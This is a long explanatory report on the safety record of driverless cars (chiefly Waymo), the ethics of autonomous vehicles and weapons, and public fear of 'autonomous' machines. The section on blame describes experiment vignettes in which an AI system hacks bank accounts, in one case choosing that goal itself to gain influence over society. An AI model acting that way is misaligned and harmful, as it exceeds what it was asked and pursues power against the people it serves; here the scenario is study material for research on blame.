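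An independent study also found a large reduction, though a smaller one for crashes overall. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, examined crashes from 2021 to 2024. During that period, companies had to report even minor scrapes to the regulator, but people often don't report them to anyone, so the researchers counted only crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

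The overall reduction was 68%, but it varied between cities. It was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate, though the sample was small. For crashes with injuries, IIHS found a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. Waymo's advantage therefore seems larger for crashes that hurt people than for those that only damage cars.

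Driverless cars' advantage comes partly from running into things less often. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the kinds of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have, using reports from all US operators. Single-vehicle crashes made up a much smaller share of the driverless cars' crashes, 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share, depending on which crashes Jang counted. Among the more serious rear-end crashes, another vehicle ran into the driverless car about eight times as often as the driverless car ran into another vehicle, whereas for human drivers the two are equally common.

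This pattern could also mean that driverless cars brake in ways that surprise the people behind them. Jang found no sign of this, because the driverless cars in rear-end crashes were no more likely than usual to be stationary. But Waymo's own figures show a smaller reduction for rear-end crashes than for most other types. Its cars were in 88 rear-end crashes that caused injuries, compared with 169 expected for human drivers. At junctions, they were in 15 injury crashes, compared with 404 expected.

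### Is the comparison fair?

The most obvious objection is that the data come from Waymo. Even IIHS had to rely on the company's crash reports and mileage. The Cruise case shows that an operator may leave the worst part of a crash out of its report, and Jang found that operators' written accounts often omit facts recorded elsewhere on the same form. In 237 of the 512 crashes for which the form named a police agency, the written account did not mention the police and made the crash seem too minor to report.

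But Waymo would find it hard to hide enough crashes to produce these results. A crash with injuries usually leaves other records, such as police reports and insurance claims. The reinsurance company Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. As for mileage, Waymo's injury rate would match the human benchmark only if its cars had driven less than a fifth of the distance it reports.

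The benchmark is easier to dispute. If Waymo's researchers did not adjust for unreported injury crashes, the reduction would fall from 82% to about 74%. They also adjusted for busier streets by comparing Waymo with drivers in the most crash-prone areas. Without this adjustment, a fleet that worked mainly in city centres would look worse than it was, but it makes the result depend on how well the researchers estimated each area's risk. Still, the benchmark would have to be more than five times too high to cancel out the reduction.

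Waymo's roads may still be easier in ways that the benchmark doesn't account for. The company chooses where its cars drive, and none of the cities in its comparison gets much snow. Its researchers also couldn't adjust for time of day with the available mileage data, although crashes are more common late at night. More importantly, the comparison excludes freeways, where Waymo's cars drove into construction zones, so a 95% reduction in serious crashes on surface streets doesn't rule out a serious problem on freeways.

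Another objection is that many driverless cars are empty, such as those on the way to pick someone up, so a crash can't hurt anyone inside. Jang found that 52% of the driverless cars in crashes had no passengers. Among the more serious crashes, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. Counting only driverless cars with passengers raised their figure to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the original difference.

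Whether a car is empty affects how many crashes cause injuries, but not how many crashes there are. Waymo points out that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes with airbag deployments fell by 82% too. Pedestrians are also no safer when the car that hits them is empty.

The average human driver may also be too low a standard. ArenaEV's *Autonomous EVs outperform human drivers according to Waymo safety data* objects that the benchmark includes very old cars without modern safety technology. The Swiss Re study addressed this by comparing Waymo with recent car models and found only slightly smaller reductions, 86% for property damage and 90% for bodily injury.

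The average also includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Waymo cannot calculate a rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. But even if impaired or distracted drivers caused three quarters of the expected serious crashes and drove none of the miles, careful drivers would still have had 14 or 15 serious crashes over the distance in which Waymo had three.

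A lower crash rate per mile does not guarantee fewer injuries overall. At Waymo's rate, robotaxis could drive more than five miles for every mile of human driving they replaced without increasing injury crashes. But a robotaxi ride that replaces a train journey, or that nobody would otherwise have taken, adds some risk without reducing the risk from human driving.

### Tesla and other operators

Outsiders can't calculate comparable crash rates for Waymo's competitors, because US rules require operators to report crashes but not mileage. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found that only Waymo volunteered its driverless miles. The IIHS study counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise, 10 involving Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox and 10 involving all the others, including crashes with a human supervisor in the car. Without mileage, these counts don't show which company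 is safer.

Tesla is especially hard to assess because most of its cars use a Level 2 system, which requires the driver to watch the road. The company publishes how many miles its customers drive between crashes with the system switched on. But if the software steers toward a barrier and the driver grabs the wheel in time, the software's error doesn't affect that figure. The figure therefore measures how the software and an attentive driver perform together, and provides little evidence of how the software would perform alone. Comparisons with the national average also have to account for the age of the cars and the roads they use.

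A supervising driver can fail in the same way as Uber's operator did. In 2024 NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers had apparently misused Tesla's Autopilot, an earlier Level 2 system. In June 2025, after the period IIHS studied, Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin, at first with an employee in the passenger seat.

Waymo's record is poor evidence about any other company's software. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Autoware.Universe, a free, downloadable driving system that is Level 4, like Waymo's, in simulation and on a test track. It had 6 of the 14 skills tested and crashed about three times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver.

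### How many miles would show fewer deaths?

Deaths are so rare that even a very dangerous fleet can go a long time without one. Suppose a fleet causes *r* deaths per mile on average. If deaths occur independently and at a constant rate, the probability that it drives *n* miles without any is

*e*^(−*rn*).

If this probability is below 5%, a record of no deaths is good evidence against a rate as high as *r*. The probability equals 5% when *rn* = ln 20, which is about 3. With no deaths in *n* miles, the 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/*n*.

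About 1.2 people die on US roads per 100 million miles driven. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 3 ÷ (1.2 / 100 million) = 250 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is no worse. Waymo's early comparison with human drivers covered only 7.1 million miles. If there were no deaths over that distance, the upper bound on its death rate would be 42 per 100 million miles, or 35 times the national rate.

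Waymo's cars have driven more than 250 million miles, but people have died in crashes involving them. In January 2025 a speeding car hit a line of vehicles waiting at a traffic light in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another vehicle. In September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe died after he ran into the back of a Waymo and another driver hit him and fled. Each death raises the upper bound on the estimated death rate and the number of miles needed to show that the rate is low.

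| Deaths | Upper bound on the rate | Miles needed to show a rate of at most 1.2 per 100 million | Upper bound after 271.3 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 250 million | 1.1 per 100 million |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 395 million | 1.7 per 100 million |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 525 million | 2.3 per 100 million |
| 3 | 7.8/*n* | 646 million | 2.9 per 100 million |

With two deaths, Waymo's observed rate is about 0.7 deaths per 100 million miles, below the national rate. But the upper bound is 2.3, so the true rate could be nearly twice the national one. There were probably not many more deaths up to June 2026, because Waymo's figures imply only three crashes with a serious injury or death on surface streets. Some crashes could still be missing, since Waymo leaves a crash out of this category until it obtains the police report.

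The human rate includes crashes involving people who did not cause them. If both deaths were excluded because other drivers apparently caused them, those crashes would have to be excluded from the human rate too.

The national rate is only a rough standard. It includes freeways and country roads, where Waymo does little or none of its driving. It also counts each death once, however many vehicles were involved, while the table counts any death in a crash that involved a Waymo. A benchmark that counted each vehicle in a fatal crash would be higher and easier to beat. Waymo has prepared benchmarks for fatal crashes but does not yet report its own rate separately, because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result.

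Waymo's researchers simulated fatal crashes that had happened in Chandler, Arizona. Their software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they come from the company's own simulator.

The low number of serious injuries is better evidence, since fatal crashes and those that cause serious injuries often have similar causes. Minor crashes are less reliable evidence. Before the death in Tempe, Uber had recorded 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. No one could have learned from these incidents that the software could not predict the path of a woman pushing a bicycle across the road.

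Nobody can collect hundreds of millions of miles of driving data before putting cars on the road, so companies expand gradually and use each stage to justify the next. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) calls this practice "confidence bootstrapping" and describes it as inevitable, although there is a real chance that the claims behind each stage are wrong. The paper cites a proposal to limit the risk during this process.

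### One fault, thousands of cars

The formula assumes that deaths are independent and that the rate stays constant. Shared software can make both assumptions false. One person misreading a road sign doesn't make other drivers more likely to misread it, but every robotaxi with the same software may make the same mistake.

As Waymo's fleet grows, each fault puts more people at risk at once. In May 2025, Waymo recalled 1,212 cars that might hit gates and chains across the road. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (NHTSA, 2025) estimates that 100% of these cars had the defect. A year later, NHTSA (2026) acknowledged a recall of 3,791 cars whose software might let them slow down and then drive into standing water. By November 2026, a single recall covered 4,488 cars.

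A shared fault may also stay hidden until conditions change. Thousands of cars could drive safely through a dry summer and then all encounter their first flooded road on the same night. However many miles they had driven that summer, their record would be almost no help in estimating that risk.

A company can correct a fault in every car that shares the software, which is a real advantage over human drivers. Waymo updated every affected car to stop for school buses, whereas one person learning to do so teaches other drivers nothing. A company can also withdraw a whole fleet from freeways within days, as Waymo did in November. But this advantage depends on somebody noticing the fault before it kills anyone and on the correction working. The June update on construction zones evidently did not work well enough.

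Software updates also make old mileage less informative. Waymo's comparison combines many versions of its software because the figures for a single version would be too small to be useful. Suppose a new version drives 20 million miles without a death before it is replaced. By the formula, this shows only that its death rate is below 15 per 100 million miles, a limit more than 12 times the national rate. Waymo therefore decides whether to release each version mainly from simulations, tests and a written safety argument. Crash statistics later show whether these decisions have been good on average, but they can't rule out a dangerous fault in the current version.

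## Whose interests do autonomous machines serve when people's interests conflict?

People's interests often conflict, so a machine can serve some people by acting against others. A robotaxi that stops in a cycle lane saves its passenger a walk but forces a cyclist into traffic. A human driver decides on the spot how much each person's safety counts, while a company or an army decides it in advance for thousands of machines.

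### Passengers and pedestrians

Suppose a driverless car must either run over ten pedestrians or swerve and kill its own passenger. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, put choices like this to 1,928 Americans in six online surveys. In the first, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral to sacrifice the passenger. The participants also rated how cars should be programmed, from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimize deaths), and the median answer was 85. But in the second survey, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger when that would save just one pedestrian.

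Participants were much less keen to own a car that would sacrifice its passengers to save more people. In one survey, 259 people imagined riding with a companion, such as a family member, and rated from 1 to 100 how likely they were to buy each kind of car. The median was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice them. Another 267 participants divided 100 points between different algorithms. The algorithm that killed its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for a car to buy themselves.

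This is a social dilemma, because each buyer does better with a car that protects its passengers, while everyone would be safer if all cars minimized deaths. Governments often solve such dilemmas by making the better choice compulsory, but most participants disliked that idea too. Their median likelihood of buying an autonomous car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it.

Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that a law meant to save lives could increase deaths if it delayed the adoption of safer cars. Suppose driverless cars would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, and a law requiring them to minimize deaths in these dilemmas would prevent ten more. If the law delayed the cars by one year, it would take a century to make up for the 1,000 additional deaths.

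These answers are weak evidence of what people would buy, because the participants earned 25 cents each for imagining a product that was not on sale. Robotaxi passengers also don't buy the car or choose its software, but the company that chooses the software still has a commercial reason to favour passengers, who pay the fares, over pedestrians.

### The Moral Machine

In *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Awad and colleagues collected nearly 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Visitors to a website saw a car with failed brakes and chose whether it should stay on course or swerve, which determined who died. The 13 dilemmas in each session varied the potential victims' species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve to spare them.

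Because the website combined these features at random, the researchers could estimate the effect of each one separately. Being young instead of old raised a character's chance of survival by 49 percentage points. Participants also strongly preferred saving people over animals and more lives over fewer, but only weakly preferred saving pedestrians over passengers. The preference for the young was much weaker in a cluster of mostly Asian countries, so a car that followed local opinion would treat old people differently in different countries.

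The participants had chosen to visit the site, and many were young men, so they were not a representative sample of their countries. Even a representative sample would show only what people prefer. Participants tended to spare executives over homeless people, for example, and few would want engineers to build that preference into a car.

A German government commission had already rejected this kind of ranking in 2017. Its 20 rules for automated driving put people ahead of animals and property, and forbid cars to distinguish between potential victims by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. The commission said that programming cars to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. But it held that engineers cannot standardize answers to true life-and-death dilemmas in advance, and that those who create the risks of driving must not sacrifice people who have no part in creating them.

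### Risk in ordinary driving

Critics object that such dilemmas almost never happen. Real cars can rarely predict exactly who will die, and a car that can still steer precisely can usually brake. In the Tempe crash, for instance, the software failed to recognize the one person in front of the car and was not choosing between victims.

Bonnefon and colleagues reply that even very rare events will happen once there are millions of cars, and that the software needs some rule for them. They accept that their scenarios left out uncertainty. This is a serious omission, because most conflicts between road users are about risk.

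Ordinary driving distributes risk all the time. Driving faster saves passengers a few minutes but makes any collision more dangerous for pedestrians. In *Can You Program Ethics Into a Self-Driving Car?* (2016), the transport researcher Noah Goodall discusses a Google patent in which a car between a lorry and a small car moves slightly towards the small car to reduce its own risk. Many human drivers would do the same, but Goodall asks whether the people in the small car should bear more risk just because their car is small.

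The table shows a similar choice with invented numbers. A robotaxi is passing between a cyclist and a lorry, and its engineers have estimated how often each position it could take would lead to a serious injury.

| Position | Cyclists injured per 10 million passes | Passengers injured per 10 million passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer to the cyclist | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Middle | 2 | 2 | 4 |
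| Closer to the lorry | 1 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

If every injury counts equally, the car should move towards the cyclist. If a cyclist's injury counts twice as much as a passenger's, the car should keep to the middle, and if it counts three times as much, the car should move towards the lorry. One reason to give the cyclist more weight is that only the passenger benefits from the trip. The German rule about people who have no part in creating a risk also supports giving the cyclist more weight, but it does not specify how much.

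Over billions of passes, a self-driving car's choice of position when passing cyclists determines how many people get hurt and which ones. A single pass doesn't look like a moral dilemma, and the cyclist usually notices nothing. A company can make this choice without realizing it by programming its software to minimize total injuries.

Safer driving can also benefit everyone. Waymo reports large reductions both in injuries overall and in injuries to pedestrians and cyclists, so its cars do not seem to protect passengers by endangering other people. The conflict is over how to divide the remaining risk.

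### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Armies use weapons to harm people or destroy things on purpose, whereas cars harm people as a side effect. An autonomous weapon therefore acts against somebody's interests even when it works perfectly. The debate about these weapons is over which harms are acceptable and how much control people must keep.

The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, notes that there is no internationally agreed definition of an autonomous weapon. The US Department of Defense's policy directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) calls a weapon autonomous if it selects its own targets once activated. A weapon is *semi-autonomous* if it attacks only targets that an operator has selected, even if it steers itself to them. For example, a missile that homes in on a particular formation of tanks that an operator picked out is semi-autonomous.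 A missile that searches an area for any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because choosing a type of target does not count as selecting a target.

Under the directive, most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use. The main exception is weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks, as long as they target objects rather than people and operators can stop them. All weapons the directive covers must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the department does not make clear what level is appropriate or who decides. A Senate committee put the same phrase into a draft defence bill in June 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

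These definitions date from January 2023 and may change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (5 June 2026) ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition should also cover the software that links finding a target to striking it. Under the 2023 wording, a weapon still counts as semi-autonomous even if software proposes every target and an operator only approves them, though that approval can become a formality, as it can with AI agents.

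The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses a similar definition but emphasizes that the user does not choose or know the specific target, or the exact time and place of the strike. After someone activates the weapon, its sensors trigger a strike when they detect something that matches a general *target profile*, such as the shape and heat of a tank. The ICRC therefore regards landmines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, while the US directive excludes them.

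### Can a machine follow the laws of war?

The laws of war protect people on both sides. The rule of *distinction* forbids attacks on civilians and on soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. The rule of *proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

Critics doubt that machines can apply either rule. A farmer with a rifle may look much like a fighter, and a soldier can surrender in ways that no target profile includes. Proportionality is even harder to apply, because there is no agreed way to weigh civilian lives against military advantage. Engineers could put numbers on both, as Car A's designers did for collisions and needless stops, but the right numbers would change from one attack to the next. In 2021 the ICRC recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people or have unpredictable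 effects, and restricting the rest.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that robots should be compared with real soldiers. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he cites a US Army survey of troops who had served in Iraq, in which about one in ten admitted to mistreating civilians. Robots would not act out of fear or revenge, and because they would not need to protect themselves, they could hold their fire until they were sure of a target. Arkin thinks robots with software that blocks unlawful attacks could eventually follow the laws of war better than people do.

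His evidence shows that soldiers often behave badly, but it doesn't show that machines would behave better. Waymo could compare its cars with human drivers over hundreds of millions of miles on the same streets. Autonomous weapons have no such record, and enemies will try to deceive them. A robot also holds its fire only if its commander wants it to. If losing robots is expensive, or the commander cares little about the civilians nearby, he may prefer a robot that shoots sooner.

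Obedience can be dangerous too. In its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch warned that a dictator could use fully autonomous weapons against his own people without fearing that his troops would turn on him. Soldiers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, but a weapon that cannot set its own goals would carry it out unless its designers, with the permission of the government buying it, had built in limits.

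### Who answers for the deaths?

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He argues that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, and then considers who that could be here. The programmers built a machine that learns and makes its own choices, so they may not have been able to predict the attack. The commander did not order it. Punishing the machine would be pointless, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

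Sparrow's argument is most convincing for a machine that is close to self-governing. Existing weapons match sensor readings to profiles that people wrote or trained them to recognize. A commander who releases one near a village, knowing that it often mistakes tractors for tanks, is reckless in much the same way as one who fires inaccurate artillery there. Responsibility is harder to assign if the weapon had passed its tests and the error was new. Under the White House's memorandum, commanders remain accountable for the lawful use of AI. Such a rule makes someone answerable for a mistake, but Sparrow could reply that it is unfair to blame a commander who could not have foreseen it.

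### Dignity

Some critics would oppose autonomous weapons even if the weapons made fewer mistakes than soldiers. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, argued in a 2013 report that machines should not have the power of life and death over people. On this view, being killed by a machine violates human dignity because the machine cannot understand what it means to kill someone and treats its victim as data.

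But soldiers already kill people they know nothing about. An artillery crew may never see its victims or consider them as individuals. Defenders of the dignity argument can answer that a person still decided to fire at that place and could have decided not to. That difference is real, but it may matter less to the people in danger. If an autonomous weapon would kill five civilians where soldiers would kill ten, using soldiers means five more civilians die. Anyone who still prefers soldiers has to explain why the manner of death matters more than those five lives.

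### When a weapon hits its own side

A weapon can also harm the side that uses it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Patriot uses radar to track and classify approaching objects, and it can fire with an operator's approval or automatically.

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado returning to Kuwait for a missile that homes in on radar. A British military inquiry found that the system's criteria for identifying such missiles were too broad, and that the signal that should have identified the aircraft as friendly was probably not working. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and fired, killing both men in the aircraft.

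On 2 April, a Patriot battery killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. In *Army of None* (2018), the former Pentagon official Paul Scharre explains that the system had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, but not to fire. They were in automatic mode, so they fired as soon as they were ready.

A US Defense Science Board task force concluded in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that its crews had learned to trust the software. This approach suited a war with heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, however, the coalition flew about 41,000 flights, while Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missile attacks. If the system misjudged one flight in 10,000, it would endanger about four friendly aircraft.

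Both shootdowns were harm by failure, since the machine did not switch sides or acquire a new goal. But its settings favoured some people on its own side over others. Broad targeting criteria and quick firing protect troops on the ground, who could die if a real missile gets through, while pilots bear the risk of a false alarm. Requiring an operator's approval would not have been enough to protect the pilots, because the operators who shot down the Tornado did approve the shot.

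### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. A review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate binding rules, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Instead, a group of government experts will draft an "instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only after that whether it should be binding.

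The United States preferred voluntary rules, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. Most participating governments thought those laws were not designed for machines that choose targets. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. But the convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

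*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft text became weaker. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. At about 2 a.m. on the final Saturday, the draft still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both. By 3:30, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the phrase about prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

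Løvold, who supports a treaty, regards the result as a failure, and the ICRC said it regretted the lack of a clear mandate. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the result a "significant step forward", since the consensus rule had made a treaty mandate impossible. The experts must now produce a text by a deadline, but the United States and Russia can each still veto binding rules at the end.

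Supporters could instead negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as governments did in 1997 to ban anti-personnel landmines. This would not require Russian or American consent, but the treaty would bind those countries only if they joined, and neither joined the landmine treaty.

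## What do people fear about self-driving cars, and does the word "autonomous" mislead them?

In recent surveys, most people say they would be uncomfortable riding in a self-driving car. Their worries include crashes, hacking, malfunctions, lost jobs and being unable to take over. Johnson and Verdicchio attribute much of the wider anxiety about AI to people misunderstanding the word "autonomous". Experiments support only part of this explanation, and product names such as Tesla's "Autopilot" have instead led people to trust the cars too much.

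### How many people are uneasy

*Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) reports the broadest recent figures. They cover 29 countries and come from the International Social Survey Programme, in which research institutes ask the same questions in each country. For the United States, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026) describes a national survey by the Pew Research Center, and *America meets the self-driving car* (Batur and Pendyala) describes a larger one. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) describes a University of Southern California survey of Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates.

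| Who answered | When | What they rated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 42,000 adults in 29 countries | Late 2022 to early 2026 | Comfort "being transported in a driverless car", from 0 to 10 | 57% answered 0 to 3 |
| 5,119 US adults | 17 to 23 February 2026 | Comfort riding in a driverless car | 71% "not too" or "not at all" comfortable |
| 8,567 US adults | February and March 2026 | Comfort riding alone in an autonomous vehicle | 25% "somewhat" or "very" comfortable |
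| 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County | 20 February to 10 May 2026 | Safety of driverless vehicles from crashes | 9% considered them safe |

Britons seem especially wary. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, from November 2026, found 73% of them uneasy about driverless cars, which made them the most wary of the eight nationalities. When YouGov asked 1,000 British adults about driverless taxis, 79% had little or no trust in them, and 85% would choose a human driver if the price and convenience were the same. Londoners are uncomfortable too, but they tend to expect that such cars will one day be as safe as human-driven ones, according to YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?*

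The results depend partly on the question. When Ipsos (2026) asked people in 31 countries whether they would feel safe in a self-driving car, 36% said safe and 36% said unsafe. The 29-country survey was much more negative, with 57% uncomfortable, though the two surveys covered different countries. But Bautista and colleagues estimate that only 5% to 7% of the variation in attitudes to driverless cars, robotic surgery and AI's effect on jobs is between countries, and the rest is between people in the same country.

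Only 5% of the Americans in the Pew survey had ridden in a driverless car. Of those, 40% said they would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of everyone else. Riding in one may reassure people, but people who are already comfortable with the idea are also more likely to try it.

The American Automobile Association (AAA) asks drivers directly about fear, which is not quite the same as discomfort. In its January 2025 survey, six in ten US drivers said they were afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle and 13% said they would trust one (Puma, *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*).

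### What worries them

Cugurullo and Acheampong (2023), in *Fear of AI*, surveyed 1,233 people in Dublin in 2018 about cars they would have no control over at all. Most were worried about each danger they were asked to rate: collisions with cyclists, pedestrians and human-driven cars, as well as hacking and system failure. Depending on the danger, between 26% and 32% were very worried.

Yet 39% of the same people were in favour of using such a car as soon as it became available, and 39% were against. Many expected benefits, including less stress and fewer accidents. Cugurullo and Acheampong treat this as evidence against the "Frankenstein complex", Isaac Asimov's idea that people would reject intelligent machines because they feared them. The sample was young (44% were aged 18 to 24, compared with 13% of the city's population), but older people had similar worries.

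People can expect self-driving cars to reduce accidents and still worry about being in one that crashes because of a mistake they cannot correct. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, three in four Americans wanted to be able to take manual control if something went wrong. People who had ridden in a self-driving car wanted this just as much as people who had not. Robotaxis may not let passengers take control, for safety reasons.

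Some fears are about jobs rather than safety. In the 29-country survey, about 60% of people were worried that AI and other machines would take over many human jobs within ten years, ranging from about 43% in Finland to 82% in the Philippines. The question was not specifically about driving, but *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (Jervis, 2026) reports that job losses are what British people fear most about driverless cars.

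Some people also see advantages in having no driver. In Los Angeles County, 23% rated driverless vehicles safe from harassment or crime, compared with 17% for Uber and Lyft cars with drivers. Among women, the figures were 21% and 13%. So some respondents worried more about the driver than about the machine, even though respondents overall rated driverless cars lowest of all forms of transport for safety from crashes.

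None of these questions is about whether a car might have aims of its own. Every danger on the Dublin list could come from a machine without aims, and a respondent who imagined a malicious car would have had no way to say so. The closest figure is about AI in general. *Deutsche wünschen sich mehr KI-Sicherheit* (2026), a press release from the German digital industry association Bitkom, reports that nearly half of Germans fear that AI could wipe out humanity, and that 92% want an emergency off-switch for every AI system. Even this doesn't isolate the fear of a machine with a will, because respondents may have been thinking of a malfunction or of someone using AI as a weapon.

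The surveys therefore establish that many people think a self-driving car might hurt them, but not that they think it might want to.

### Two explanations for the fear

Johnson and Verdicchio think that people fear AI partly because they confuse two kinds of autonomy. In people, autonomy is the capacity to decide, choose and act, and it makes them morally responsible. In a computer, it may only mean that sensors supply data the programmer did not specify, or that the machine can move around in response to those data. They accept that calling a machine autonomous can be useful shorthand, as long as nobody takes it literally.

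Johnson and Verdicchio call a second mistake *sociotechnical blindness*, which is forgetting the people and institutions that give a program any effect. A program that trades shares does nothing until people connect it to a stock exchange, and its trades matter only because people recognize them as trades. They compare some stories about runaway AI to imagining that trading bots would keep a stock exchange going after everyone had lost interest in making money. Such stories also skip the long development that would come first and the many decisions people would have to make during it.

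They still see reason to worry, because what suits investors and managers may not suit everyone else. They advise readers to "follow the humans", as an investigator of political corruption follows the money.

Hooker and Kim blame a different mistake. They argue that people equate autonomy with independence, but that a fully autonomous machine would also have to act ethically.

Johnson and Verdicchio base their diagnosis on public statements, films and academic scenarios, not on data about what ordinary people believe. But we can test it by checking whether people treat a machine described as autonomous much as they would a person, and pay little attention to whoever built it.

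### Who gets the blame

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested how blame changes when an AI is described as having more autonomy. About 160 people in the UK and the US read one of three stories in which an AI system hacks into bank accounts. In the first, the user tells it to make money by hacking. In the second, the user only tells it to make money, and the AI chooses to hack. In the third, the AI also chooses the goal, because it has worked out that money would give it more influence over society. Participants rated the blame from 0 to 100.

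| Who decided | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the method | 47 | 87 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the method | 74 | 50 |
| AI chose the goal and the method | 73 | 49 |

Participants shifted blame from the user to the AI once the AI chose the method. This may be reasonable, since asking for money is less wrong than ordering a theft. More surprisingly, whether the AI also chose its own goal made no measurable difference, even though that step brings a machine closer to self-government and philosophers consider it crucial. Participants seem to have cared about whether the AI worked out for itself how to act, regardless of who had set the goal.

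Johnson and Verdicchio could reply that participants imagined a free agent as soon as the AI chose the method, but a further experiment by Carro and Lagnado counts against this. They swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instruction and a person did the hacking. A person who was told to make money and chose to hack received a blame score of 94, compared with 74 for an AI in the same position. The difference was larger when the hacker was following an explicit order to hack, with 87 for the person and 47 for the AI. Participants still blamed the AI, but they apparently thought that a person could have refused the order and that the AI had much less choice.

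These results fit Hooker and Kim's explanation slightly better, because participants responded to independence. But the experiment measured blame rather than fear, and people can blame a machine without fearing it.

The evidence for sociotechnical blindness is also mixed. In another experiment, participants read that the AI's developer had either skipped its safety tests or run them and ignored the results. They held the developer highly responsible, and when the AI had chosen the method, they rated the developer about as much a cause of the harm as the AI. So people do notice the developer when they are told about it. However, mentioning the developer mainly reduced the ratings for the user and left those for the AI almost unchanged. When the AI had chosen the method and the story did not mention a developer, participants blamed the AI more than the user. A news report that leaves out the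 developer might have the same effect.

Outside the laboratory, people do seem to hold companies responsible for self-driving cars. In a June 2026 poll, Texans supported the idea of self-driving vehicles but wanted stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies that put them on the road (Ardary, 2026, *Poll*).

A bank theft is very different from a car crash, and findings on whom people blame for crashes vary. Carro and Lagnado cite two studies in which people blamed self-driving systems more than human drivers. But Awad, who led the Moral Machine study, and his colleagues reported in 2020 that when a human and a machine shared control of a car and both made a mistake, people blamed the machine less than the human.

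### Does the word itself matter?

These experiments varied what the machine did or who was involved, but not whether it was called "autonomous". The two US surveys allow a rough comparison between that word and "driverless". In the Pew survey, 23% of respondents said they would be at least somewhat comfortable riding in a "driverless car". In Batur and Pendyala's survey, conducted at almost the same time, 25% said the same of an "autonomous vehicle". If the word "autonomous" frightened many people, the second figure should have been lower. But the surveys used different answer scales and samples, which could hide a small effect. A better test would describe the same car to everyone and vary only the word.

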